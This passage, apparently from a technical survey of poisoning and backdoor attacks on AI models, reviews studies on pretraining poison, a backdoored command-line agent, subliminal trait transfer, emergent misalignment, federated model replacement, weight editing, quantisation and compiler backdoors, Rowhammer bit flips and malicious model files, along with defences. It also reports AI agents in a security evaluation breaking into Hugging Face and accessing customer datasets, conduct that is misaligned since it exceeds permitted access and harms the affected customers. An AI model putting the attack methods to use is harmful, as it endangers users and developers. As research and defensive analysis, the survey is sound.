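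| Belief manipulation | Favours a chosen product or false fact, with no trigger | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with a clean model. This is a weak standard, but denial of service met it easily. Without the trigger, models poisoned for denial of service wrote text indistinguishable from that of clean models. The attack still worked when the poison made up only 0.001% of the corpus, or a million tokens, and 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%.

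The failed jailbreak contradicts *Sleeper Agents*, at least for poison planted in pretraining. It fits the account above, since safety training teaches models to refuse exactly the kind of request the attacker cares about. But the trigger still often made the poisoned models answer with incoherent text, which the safety classifier didn't count as harmful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn to give a coherent harmful answer. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on only about 14 tokens per parameter, fewer than the usual 20, so a better-trained model might have kept a working jailbreak.

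### A backdoor in a command-line agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* follows a planted action, rather than planted text, through all three later stages. The target is a command-line agent, a model that turns a user's request into commands for a computer to run. When the trigger appears, the agent is supposed to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so one memorised command gives them lasting and flexible access to the victim's machine.

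The team used Qwen3, an open design from Alibaba, to pretrain models from scratch with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, and in the main runs 0.1% of those tokens were poison. The attacker in this scenario can place documents in the corpus but knows nothing about the model, its chat format or its later training.

The experiment compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that never appears in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, in this case Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. A user at that company might type such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker would not need to do anything once the model was deployed.

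The team also used two kinds of poison. Demonstrations were invented chat transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Statements were ordinary-looking technical documents that stated as fact that the trigger goes with the command. The team used a commercial language model to generate both kinds, covering 10,000 topics in many styles so that the documents had little in common besides the link between trigger and command.

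All later training used clean data. Supervised fine-tuning made five passes over about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them command-line tasks. Preference training used about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Reinforcement learning scored each of the model's attempts at 200 command-line tasks.

To measure the attack, the team gave each finished agent about 1,000 new requests and collected 32 responses to each. The table shows two attack success rates for poison at 0.1%: the share of requests for which at least one of the 32 responses contained the attacker's command, and the share of all responses that did. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

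| Trigger and poison | Measure | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, statements | At least once in 32 tries | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| File path, statements | Single try | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, statements | At least once in 32 tries | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, statements | Single try | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| File path, demonstrations | At least once in 32 tries | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
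| Rare string, demonstrations | At least once in 32 tries | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The team searched the responses for the command but didn't run it. Another language model checked a sample and judged that 98.5% of the file-path responses and 93.7% of the rare-string responses from the statement-poisoned agents would have worked as written.

Counting a request as a success if any of 32 tries works is reasonable for an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but it makes the rare trigger string look more reliable than it is. If the trigger were equally likely to work on every request, a single-try success rate of 1.8% would produce at least one success in 32 tries on roughly 40% of requests. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes came from a small group of requests, and on most of the others the trigger failed every time the agent tried.

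Clean post-training didn't weaken the backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model with statement poison and the file-path trigger, the 32-try rate was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The first figure is low because a freshly pretrained model hasn't learned to answer requests in the agent's chat format and rarely issues a sensible command of any kind, not because the association was weak. Fine-tuning taught the model to act on what it had read, including the poison.

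The controls support the claim that the poison caused this behaviour. Models trained without poison never issued the command, with or without a trigger. The poisoned agents never issued it in response to 300 standard command-line requests, and did so in at most 0.06% of responses when the team removed the rare string from its test requests. They did as well as clean agents on ability tests. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one, so a developer looking only at benchmark scores would see nothing wrong.

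The file path's large advantage over the rare string may come partly from the requests that contained it. Those requests asked the agent to set something up, and downloading and running a script is a natural way to do that. The rare-string requests were for unrelated jobs such as listing files, and the team had removed any that involved downloading or installing. Giving the poisoned agents the same setup requests with a different company's path would show how much of the 92.7% depends on the name, but the paper reports no such control.

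Statements may have worked better than demonstrations because they teach something more general. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggests that a demonstration teaches a way of replying in a chat, which later training on clean chats overwrites, while a statement teaches a supposed fact that the model can apply in any format. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. The statements also came in more styles than the demonstrations (50 versus 20), so variety could account for some of the difference.

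### Smaller doses

The team also lowered the dose for the 4-billion-parameter model, using statements and the rare string. Each of these results comes from one training run.

| Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Documents | At least once in 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

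In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, a share of 0.0005% is half a million tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that made Souly and colleagues' models write gibberish almost every time. Here the same amount produced the command in roughly 22 of 32,000 responses, spread across about 14 of 1,000 requests. The agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but it is too rare for an attacker to rely on. The smallest dose also worked better than one twenty times as large, which the team attributes to chance.

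The attack failed completely with 250 documents in all five runs, which covered both triggers and all three model sizes. These documents were about 200 tokens long, compared with 1,680 in Souly and colleagues' experiment, so the two counts of 250 aren't equivalent. Teaching a model to issue one exact command in the right situation may also take more examples than teaching it to write nonsense.

### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

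In the main runs of *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the attack became stronger with every increase in model size, and the paper warns that commercial models, which are far larger, may be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found the reverse for planted company preferences. After clean fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in their 65-million-parameter model, but less than 15% remained in their 709-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models.

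The agent result is less consistent than it first appears. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest saw about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25. Size and relative training length changed together. A few of the smaller-dose runs gave each model about 25 tokens per parameter instead, and the runs with the rare string and 50,000 statement documents allow a comparison:

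| Model | Corpus | Poisoned share | At least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Scores do not rise steadily with model size here. The middle model scored highest, at five times its average in the larger corpus with ten times as many poisoned documents. These are single runs, and repeated runs varied widely. With the file-path trigger at 0.1%, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The increase with size is still large for that trigger, since the lowest 4-billion-parameter run reached 87.9%. The evidence for an increase with the rare-string trigger is much weaker.

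The two studies also measure different things. Graf and colleagues compared each model before and after fine-tuning, so their figures show how much of the planted behaviour it kept. The agent team couldn't properly test its models before fine-tuning, so a higher final rate might mean that the larger model learned more initially. Both studies' results are compatible with larger models learning more from rare text, as Graf and colleagues' larger models did at the smallest dose.

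The lack of a trigger may explain some of the remaining disagreement, but not all of it. Clean chat data affects how a model answers ordinary questions, so it could weaken an untriggered behaviour such as a preference between two companies, but it never contains the rare string that sets off a triggered one. Yet the belief manipulation in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had no trigger either, and it lasted in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They found that context extraction worked better on larger models and saw no clear pattern with size for the other attacks.

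The variety of the poisoned data may matter more. Graf and colleagues repeated the same 40 short texts for each pair of companies. At the highest dose, their largest model would have seen each text roughly 26,000 times, assuming about 50 tokens per text. The agent team used around half a million different documents. Zhang and colleagues were in between, planting beliefs with 40 training questions for each of 100 comparisons. A model that has memorised 40 passages may not apply them after it has learned a new way of answering.

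Differences in the poison's wording don't clearly explain why some planted behaviour survives and some doesn't. Ordinary prose worked better than chat transcripts in the agent experiment, but when Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels from their texts, the effect on their largest model disappeared after fine-tuning. Those unlabelled texts were still questions with answers, though, rather than statements of a rule. To separate these explanations, a study would need to plant behaviour both with and without a trigger in the same models, which neither team did.

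### Traits that pass through filtered data

Planted behaviour can also pass from one model to another. Developers often train a "student" model to imitate the output of a "teacher", a method called distillation, and filter that output to remove anything unwanted. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that filtering may not be enough. They told a teacher that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any response that wasn't a properly formatted list. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on those lists, showed a much stronger preference for owls.

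According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models named their teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through maths problems. A teacher that gave harmful answers passed this behaviour on through number lists, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither the researchers nor the language models they used as classifiers could reliably find the trait in the data.

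The transfer usually fails when the teacher and student have different origins. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same starting point. The later version in Nature, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, describes the condition for transfer as the teacher and student having the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

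Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point matters. Take a model with a single output f. The teacher and student begin with the same parameters, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change d. On any input x, their outputs now differ by about ∇f(x) · d, where ∇f(x) is the direction in which the parameters raise the output fastest. One step of training the student to copy the teacher changes the student's parameters by:

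s = α (∇f(x) · d) ∇f(x)

The dot product of this change with the teacher's is:

s · d = α (∇f(x) · d)²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whether x is a list of numbers, a photo of a shoe, or any other input. If the student starts from other parameters, its gradient is different, so the product is no longer a square and can have either sign. The theorem covers one sufficiently small step and doesn't guarantee that a trait will be visible after thousands of steps. It also doesn't strictly apply to the owl teacher, which got its preference from an instruction rather than a change in its parameters.

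Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, dispute how general the effect is. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights W₀ and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B and A are thin matrices, α is a scaling constant, and the rank r sets how many numbers training can adjust. For a 4,000 × 4,000 weight matrix, rank 8 means adjusting 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. In tests on open models, a preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at lower and higher ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained.

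The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. A Qwen model fine-tuned at rank 32 with its default system prompt named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested without one, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The model's own name had become an accidental trigger, since most of the effect went away when the researchers switched off the LoRA addition at just the word "Qwen" in the prompt.

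"Artifact" may be too strong a word. Clarke and colleagues passed their German-speaking trait to a Gemma model at every rank from 1 to 64, and also with all the weights trained, although the trait later disappeared in most of those full runs. Cloud and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small digit classifier. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how its fine-tuning service works, so the GPT results could have a different explanation. Nief and colleagues do show that the effect is fragile in open models, which makes it unreliable for an attacker who can't choose the training settings.

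The requirement for a shared base model is fairly easy to meet, because many developers build on the same few open models. Clarke and colleagues also cite later work in which subliminal learning passed on backdoors as well as simple preferences. A developer who distils a backdoored model therefore can't assume that the new model is free of the backdoor just because the trigger never appears in the training questions. Clarke and colleagues also cite a result that favours the defender. When a quarter of the data came from a teacher without the trait, almost none of the trait was passed on.

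### Narrow training that changes general behaviour

Fine-tuning data that looks harmless, or at least limited to one subject, can also change how a model behaves on other subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes. Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary reports that the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave hostile or harmful answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers.

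The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant writing it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code didn't cause the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The model may have learned to act like an assistant that harms its users and carried this over to other subjects, but Nature Asia notes that the mechanism remains unclear.

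An attacker could hide planted behaviour behind a trigger. *Emergent Misalignment* reports that models trained to write insecure code only when a trigger was present also gave hostile answers only when it was present. The poisoned data in this case teaches one bad behaviour, but the trigger also activates many others that the attacker wrote no examples of.

Poison can consist entirely of true statements. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, describes a model that was fine-tuned on outdated bird names and then called the electrical telegraph a major recent invention. The researchers also built a set of 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, each harmless on its own and none enough to identify him. Clarke and colleagues report that training on 90 such examples gave a model the intended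 persona, and that mixing in 3,000 ordinary examples confined the persona to prompts with the trigger. A reviewer who checked the examples one at a time would have little reason to reject any of them. But the researchers say they didn't test a realistic attack or any defences, and the bird names had a much weaker effect on open models than on GPT-4.1.

Later clean training doesn't reliably remove the broad hostility that narrow fine-tuning can cause. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies on models with this problem: mixing the bad data with good data, fine-tuning afterwards on helpful and harmless answers, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to each bad training example that openly asks for the bad behaviour, hoping the model will misbehave only when it gets that instruction. With all three remedies, models could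 pass ordinary safety tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original training data, even though no attacker had planted a trigger.

Triggers can also be hard to guess. In Clarke and colleagues' cheating experiment, the instruction used in training became a trigger for harmful answers. The model also gave harmful answers to 9.5% of questions under a similar instruction that it had never seen and that didn't mention cheating, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. Under a normal assistant prompt its rate was 4.5%, so a developer who tested only that prompt would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

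## Changing a model's parameters directly

An attacker who can write to a model's parameters can test each change immediately and keep adjusting until the model does what they want, without having to predict how poisoned data will affect training. They can also be much more precise, sometimes changing a single parameter.

Changing a model's parameters directly is difficult because it requires access. Anyone can post a comment that a crawler might collect, but an attacker who wants to change a stored parameter needs a role in the training process, control of a copy of the model that other people download, or influence over the software or hardware that runs it.

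### One update in federated learning

Federated learning gives every participant some of that access by design. It lets many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. A phone keyboard that predicts the next word can learn this way from what people type. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random selection of devices. Each one trains the model on its own data and returns its changes, and the server combines them:

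new G = G + (η/n) × the sum of (Lᵢ − G) over the selected devices

Here G is the shared model, Lᵢ is the version device i produced, n is the total number of participants, and η is a learning rate the server sets.

A participant who trains on poisoned data and otherwise follows the rules has little effect, because the server multiplies their change by η/n. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that an attacker can cancel this out in advance. The attacker trains a backdoored model X and then submits:

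L = G + (n/η) × (X − G)

The server's factor of η/n cancels the attacker's factor of n/η, so the new shared model is X plus the honest participants' changes, which mostly offset each other once the model is nearly trained. This technique is called model replacement.

Suppose the shared model is the malware detector with a threshold of 5, n is 100 and η is 1. An attacker who wants a threshold of 7 submits 5 + 100 × 2 = 205. The server adds a hundredth of the difference between 205 and 5, which raises the threshold by 2. If nine honest participants each submit 5.1, together they add only 0.009. With a neural network, the attacker does the same to every parameter, so one device can rewrite the whole model. An attacker who doesn't know n or η can start with a small factor and raise it each round until the backdoor works.

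The team tested the attack on an image classifier with 100 participants and a word predictor trained on posts by 83,293 Reddit users. They made the classifier label certain cars, such as green ones or ones with racing stripes, as birds, and made the predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Such inputs activate the backdoors without being altered. One malicious participant in one round raised the attack success rate to almost 100%, with no loss of accuracy on the main task. Poisoning that participant's data without scaling the update failed to plant a backdoor in a single round.

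Attackers who could take part repeatedly needed to control only 8 of the roughly 80,000 Reddit users for a 50% success rate. By the paper's figures, data poisoning would need at least 50 times as many participants to match this. The introduction puts the number at 400, while the results put it at 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000.

The honest participants keep training the model, which gradually erases the backdoor. Backdoors planted early in training disappeared quickly, but those planted when the model was nearly finished tended to last, and even a weak one worked for more than 20 rounds. The green-car backdoor wore off faster than one based on striped walls. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars look more like the other participants' images, so clean training is more likely to overwrite what the model learned about them.

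Later researchers doubt that full replacement is practical. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) treats it as less realistic than a slower attack in which malicious participants send backdoored updates over many rounds. In experiments from *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), scaling malicious weights by 5 or 10 raised the attack's success only slightly and lowered the model's accuracy. That paper also argues that privacy protections make scaling difficult.

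Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined update, helps the attacker because nobody can see that one contribution is 100 times too large. Clipping limits how far an attacker can scale up an update by capping the size of each one. But the attack still worked for some sentences when 5% of the 1,000 participants in a round were attackers. Clipping and added noise strong enough to stop the attack also made the word predictor much less accurate. Using a median instead of an average limits the attack too, because one extreme value can't move a median far, but it cut the predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even with no attack under way.

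### Editing a published model

Anyone can download an open model, change it and upload the result. In 2023, the French start-up Mithril Security did this with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model. It edited the model to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. It then uploaded this version, which it called PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of the real developer's name, EleutherAI.

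Mithril used ROME, a method that researchers had developed for correcting facts in language models. ROME treats one weight matrix W as a lookup table that turns a vector k, standing for a subject, into a vector v with information about it. To make the subject k* return v* instead, it computes:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C records how strongly ordinary text uses each direction of k. Multiplying by C⁻¹ puts most of the change in directions that ordinary text rarely uses, much as the inverse Hessian does for poisoned data.

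For example, a row of W might have the weights (2, 0), and ordinary text might use the first direction 100 times as heavily as the second. The row returns 2 for the subject k* = (1, 1), and the attacker wants it to return 5. The formula changes the weights to about (2.03, 2.97). The row then returns 5 for the subject, and 2.03 instead of 2 for an ordinary input of (1, 0).

In GPT-J, the edited matrix holds about 67 million numbers, just over 1% of the model. Mithril reported that the edited model scored within 0.1 percentage points of the original on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language. This is weak evidence that the edit is hard to detect, since ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge about the Moon, but few users would test a model on one particular fact.

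*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted this kind of editing to plant backdoors with triggers. It needed only 15 examples and changed only a small part of the model. The attack success rate reached 100% in some tests, and the backdoor remained after further fine-tuning.

Both attacks require a full copy of the parameters and a way to get people to use the altered version. They fail against anyone who downloads the model from its real developer, unless the attacker has broken into that developer's account.

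### Backdoors that appear after quantisation

Many people run models that have been compressed by quantisation, which rounds each parameter to one of a limited set of values so that the model takes up less memory. Many different full-precision models round to the same quantised one, and an attacker can use this to publish a model that behaves well until someone quantises it.

Suppose a bad behaviour appears when ten weights add up to more than 0.8, and quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1. If every weight is 0.06, the total is 0.6 and the published model behaves normally. After rounding, every weight is 0.1, the total is 1.0 and the behaviour appears.

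Egashira and colleagues built language models like this in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). They fine-tuned a model to misbehave and worked out the range of values that would round to each of its quantised weights. Then they trained the misbehaviour out of the full-precision model while keeping every weight within its range. The method can change most of the parameters, but the last step changes each one only slightly.

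Their follow-up, *Mind the Gap* (2025), attacked GGUF, a popular file format for running models on personal computers. In the strongest results, quantisation raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points, the rate of inserting the attacker's chosen content by 85.0 points, and the rate of refusing harmless requests by 30.1 points.

The attacker needs to publish a model that people will quantise, and to know which rounding methods they are likely to use. Someone who runs the model at full precision never sees the malicious behaviour. Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantising disrupted the 2024 attack, because it pushed some of them across a rounding boundary. Developers can also run their safety tests on the quantised version they will use, although the tests could still miss a rare trigger.

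### Backdoors in the architecture or the compiler

Some attackers put the backdoor in f, the calculation that uses the parameters θ, and leave θ itself unchanged. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar and colleagues, 2022) gave an image network an extra path that detects a checkerboard pattern and passes a signal straight to the later layers. The path works whatever the parameters are, so the backdoor survived even when the user discarded all of them and retrained the network on clean data.

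To plant this backdoor, an attacker must supply the code that defines the model's structure. The extra path is visible in that code, but reviewers may not recognise it. In a later user study, reported in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (2024), machine-learning developers identified suspicious components as backdoors in only 37% of cases.

A compiler translates a model into instructions for a particular processor. *ImpNet* (Clifford and colleagues, 2022) used a malicious compiler to add a branch that checks the input for a trigger and returns the attacker's output if the trigger is present. Inspecting the training data, parameters or architecture can't reveal the attack, because the original model contains no sign of it. The attacker needs control of the compiler, and someone who examined the compiled program could in principle find the added branch.

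Chen and colleagues showed in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) that a compiler that nobody has tampered with can activate a backdoor hidden in a model. Compilers rearrange arithmetic to make it faster, which slightly changes the rounding. The team built models in which a trigger had no effect before compilation but worked every time afterwards, across six models and three commercial compilers. As with quantisation, the attacker controls only the published model, and testing the version that people download would miss the backdoor.

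### Flipping bits in memory

A running model's parameters are stored in memory, where an attacker on the same machine may be able to change them even without permission to write to that memory. Memory chips hold bits as electric charge in rows of cells. Quickly reading one row many thousands of times can drain charge from neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits, an effect called Rowhammer.

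Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first such flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They flipped eight bits across four sections of its memory. One flip can do a lot of damage because it can change a weight's scale. A 16-bit weight has five exponent bits, which set its scale, and changing the top one from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so 0.02 becomes about 1,311. Any weight smaller than 2 has a 0 in that position.

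The team tested five image classifiers, moving each one around in memory so that a known vulnerable bit fell on a different weight each time. Flipping the top exponent bit cut average accuracy from 71.3% to 0.1%, while flipping one of the bits that hold a number's digits barely changed it. These figures come from the most damaging of 50 attempts, though about eight were usually enough.

The attacker had to run ordinary user programs on a GPU that customers used in turns and that had error correction switched off. The victim's software also had to reuse freed memory immediately, so that the attacker could place the model over a vulnerable bit. The same methods produced no bit flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080. An attempt on 32-bit weights failed because none of the known flips landed on the top exponent bit. Giving each customer a separate partition of the GPU's memory would block the attack.

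A classifier that is wrong 99.9% of the time is easy to notice. A backdoor is less obvious, but the attacker has to choose the bits more carefully. *TBT* (2019) planted one in an image classifier by flipping 84 of its 88 million bits. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, objected that such work relied on software simulations, which often assumed flips that real memory doesn't allow. They attacked real hardware, and they needed fewer flips because they chose the trigger and the flips together.

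*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of bit flips needed to one. The attack, OneFlip, flips a bit to enlarge a weight in the last layer that connects one feature to the attacker's chosen class. For example, one flip turns 0.75 into 1.5. The attacker then computes a trigger that strongly activates that feature, so that the enlarged weight determines the outcome. On average, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time and reduced ordinary accuracy by 0.06%.

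An attacker using OneFlip needs the exact weights, a vulnerable memory cell in the right place, a program running on the victim's machine and a way to present the trigger. The tests covered image classifiers, so they don't show that one flip could plant a useful backdoor in a large language model.

Bit flips are a form of model poisoning, but they happen after deployment, so they don't fit the usual division between training-time and inference-time attacks. *ROBBIN* (2026) classes them as inference-time attacks because of when they happen, even though the parameters change. It contrasts them with backdoors planted in training, which a developer has a chance to find before deployment.

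### Malicious code in a model file

A downloaded model file can also harm its user without any learned behaviour. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions as well as numbers. Loading such a file may run any code the sender put in it, with the same permissions as the user. That code can steal passwords before the model produces any output, whereas altered parameters can do harm only through the model's outputs.

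The security firm HiddenLayer reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that someone had copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word and added instructions to run a script called loader.py. The script appeared to load a model while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, that command led to a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS it failed silently. The attacker could change the command at any time without editing the repository.

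The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers the download count almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, 657 had names that looked automatically generated. Hugging Face removed the repository after the report.

Datasets can also carry code. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's processing system to run commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. A later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists five customer datasets that the agents accessed but no other affected customer-facing models or datasets.

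### Safe formats, signatures and error correction

The safetensors format avoids the risk of pickle files because it stores only numbers and a description of their layout. Since early 2025, PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, has also blocked arbitrary instructions by default when loading a model file. Neither measure would have protected someone who followed the fake Privacy Filter's instructions, since the malware was in a separate script. A safe format also doesn't protect against a backdoor in the parameters themselves, because it stores them unchanged.

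A checksum, a hash of the whole file, helps only if the user gets the correct value from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because an attacker who uploads an edited model can publish a matching hash next to it. A digital signature solves part of this problem. The publisher hashes every file in the release and signs the list of hashes with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025.

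A signature shows who published the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the publisher trained the model on clean data. How much it helps depends on where the attack takes place:

| Attack | Would checking the signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Scaled federated update | No, because the developer signs the model after the attack |
| Edited copy under a similar name | Yes, if the user insists on the real developer's key |
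| Quantisation backdoor | Only if someone other than the signer planted it |
| Architecture backdoor | Only if someone added it after signing, to code that the signature covers |
| Compiler backdoor | No, because compilation comes after the check |
| Bit flip in memory | No, because the file on disk doesn't change |
| Malicious script | Only if the user refuses code from unknown signers |

Signing each intermediate version, along with the code and compiler settings that produced it, would cover more of these gaps, but it would still depend on honest signers. Inspecting the parameters can't fully replace that trust, because cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard assumptions.

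The main defence against bit flips is error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair small errors. On the A6000, switching it on slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. It stopped the original GPUHammer attack, so NVIDIA recommended it.

That advice is no longer sufficient. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) hammered the critical rows more intensely and produced about 14,000 flips per memory bank on an A6000 without ECC, compared with two in the original attack. The card's ECC corrects one flipped bit in each 16 bytes and detects two, but three can pass as a single correctable error. With ECC on, the team still caused 94 detected but uncorrectable errors and one undetected error across four banks. The detected errors crashed the card about once an hour.

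Lin and colleagues used the missed error to take full control of the host computer. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack took less than two minutes. They didn't use it to alter a model's weights, but someone with full control of the computer could overwrite them. The attack produced no bit flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tried, or on those with HBM or GDDR6X memory.

ECC therefore still stops most flips on vulnerable cards. It can also alert operators to an attack, because a sudden rise in corrected errors may mean that someone is hammering the memory. The count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, so operators need to watch it from the start. They can also periodically hash the parameters in memory and reload the model from a verified file if the hash changes, although a backdoor could act before the next check.

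## What an attacker can do with a poisoned model

Anyone who can send text to a model can already try to jailbreak it, extract private data from it or make it waste computing time. An attacker who has also influenced its training may succeed more often, use inputs that look innocent, or rely on the victim to type the trigger. In a few cases, they can cause behavior that no input to a clean model would produce. How much poisoning adds depends on whether the attacker wants to extract secrets (confidentiality), cause wrong or forbidden outputs (integrity) or make the system unusable (availability).

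### Making other people's records easier to find

Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. In membership inference, an attacker queries a trained model about a particular record and uses the model's confidence to guess whether that record was in the training set. If the training set came from a medical trial, a correct guess can reveal a diagnosis.

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who adds a few examples to the training set can guess far more accurately whether it also contains a target record. Adding correctly labelled copies of the record would make guessing harder, because the model would then be confident about it whether or not the original was there. The added examples instead have to make the model's output on the record depend on whether the original was there.

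Suppose a classifier gives each input the majority label among its five nearest training examples. An attacker can poison it so that a single query on a target example reveals whether that example was in the original training set. The attacker adds four exact copies of the target, two with the right label and two with the same wrong label, and a fifth, very slightly altered copy with that wrong label. If the target was already in the training set, the five nearest examples are the original and the four exact copies. Three of these have the right label, so the classifier returns it. If the target wasn't there, the five nearest are the attacker's examples, three of which have the wrong label, so the classifier returns that instead.

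Neural networks rarely have such neat ties, but mislabelled copies have a similar effect. They teach the model the wrong label, so a correctly labelled original becomes an outlier with an unusually strong influence on the model. For one photo of a ship, models were at least 99.98% confident in the right label whether or not they had trained on it. With 16 mislabelled copies added to the training data, confidence in that label was between 0.4% and 28.5% in models that had trained on the original and at most 2.4% in those that hadn't.

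The team tested the attack on 250 photos from CIFAR-10, setting it to wrongly flag only 0.1% of photos from outside the training set. Adding eight mislabelled copies of each target to the training data raised the share of training photos the attack identified from 7% to 59%. Photos that had been hard to identify lost the most privacy. Among the hardest 5%, four copies raised the rate from 0.1% to 43%.

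Poisoning can also expose secrets in training text. Tramèr and colleagues hid random six-digit numbers in the training text of small language models and counted how many guesses an attacker needed to find them. The median fell from 9,018 to 230 when the attacker chose the text just before the number and added 64 copies of that text followed by zeros. An attacker can sometimes choose the text before someone else's secret, for example by sending the message that the victim replies to. When the attacker could not choose that text, the 64 copies reduced the median only by a factor of about 3.5.

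These attacks require the attacker to know the target record, or something very close to it, in advance. Limiting how much any one example could add to the loss greatly weakened the attack on chosen photos, but it had no effect on an attacker who supplied half the training data and gave all of it the same label. An attacker could supply that much data if two hospitals train a joint model using cryptography that hides their records from each other. A dishonest hospital could follow the protocol exactly and still learn more about the other's patients.

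### Pretrained models that store their users' data

Many developers download a pretrained model and fine-tune it on private data. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered such models so that fine-tuning would write some of the private examples into the weights, where an attacker could later read them.

Each "data trap" is one unit of the network, with output max(0, w · x + b). The attacker sets its weights w and bias b so that very few inputs activate it. When a private example x̂ does, a training step of size η makes these changes:

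w′ = w − ηg x̂

b′ = b − ηg

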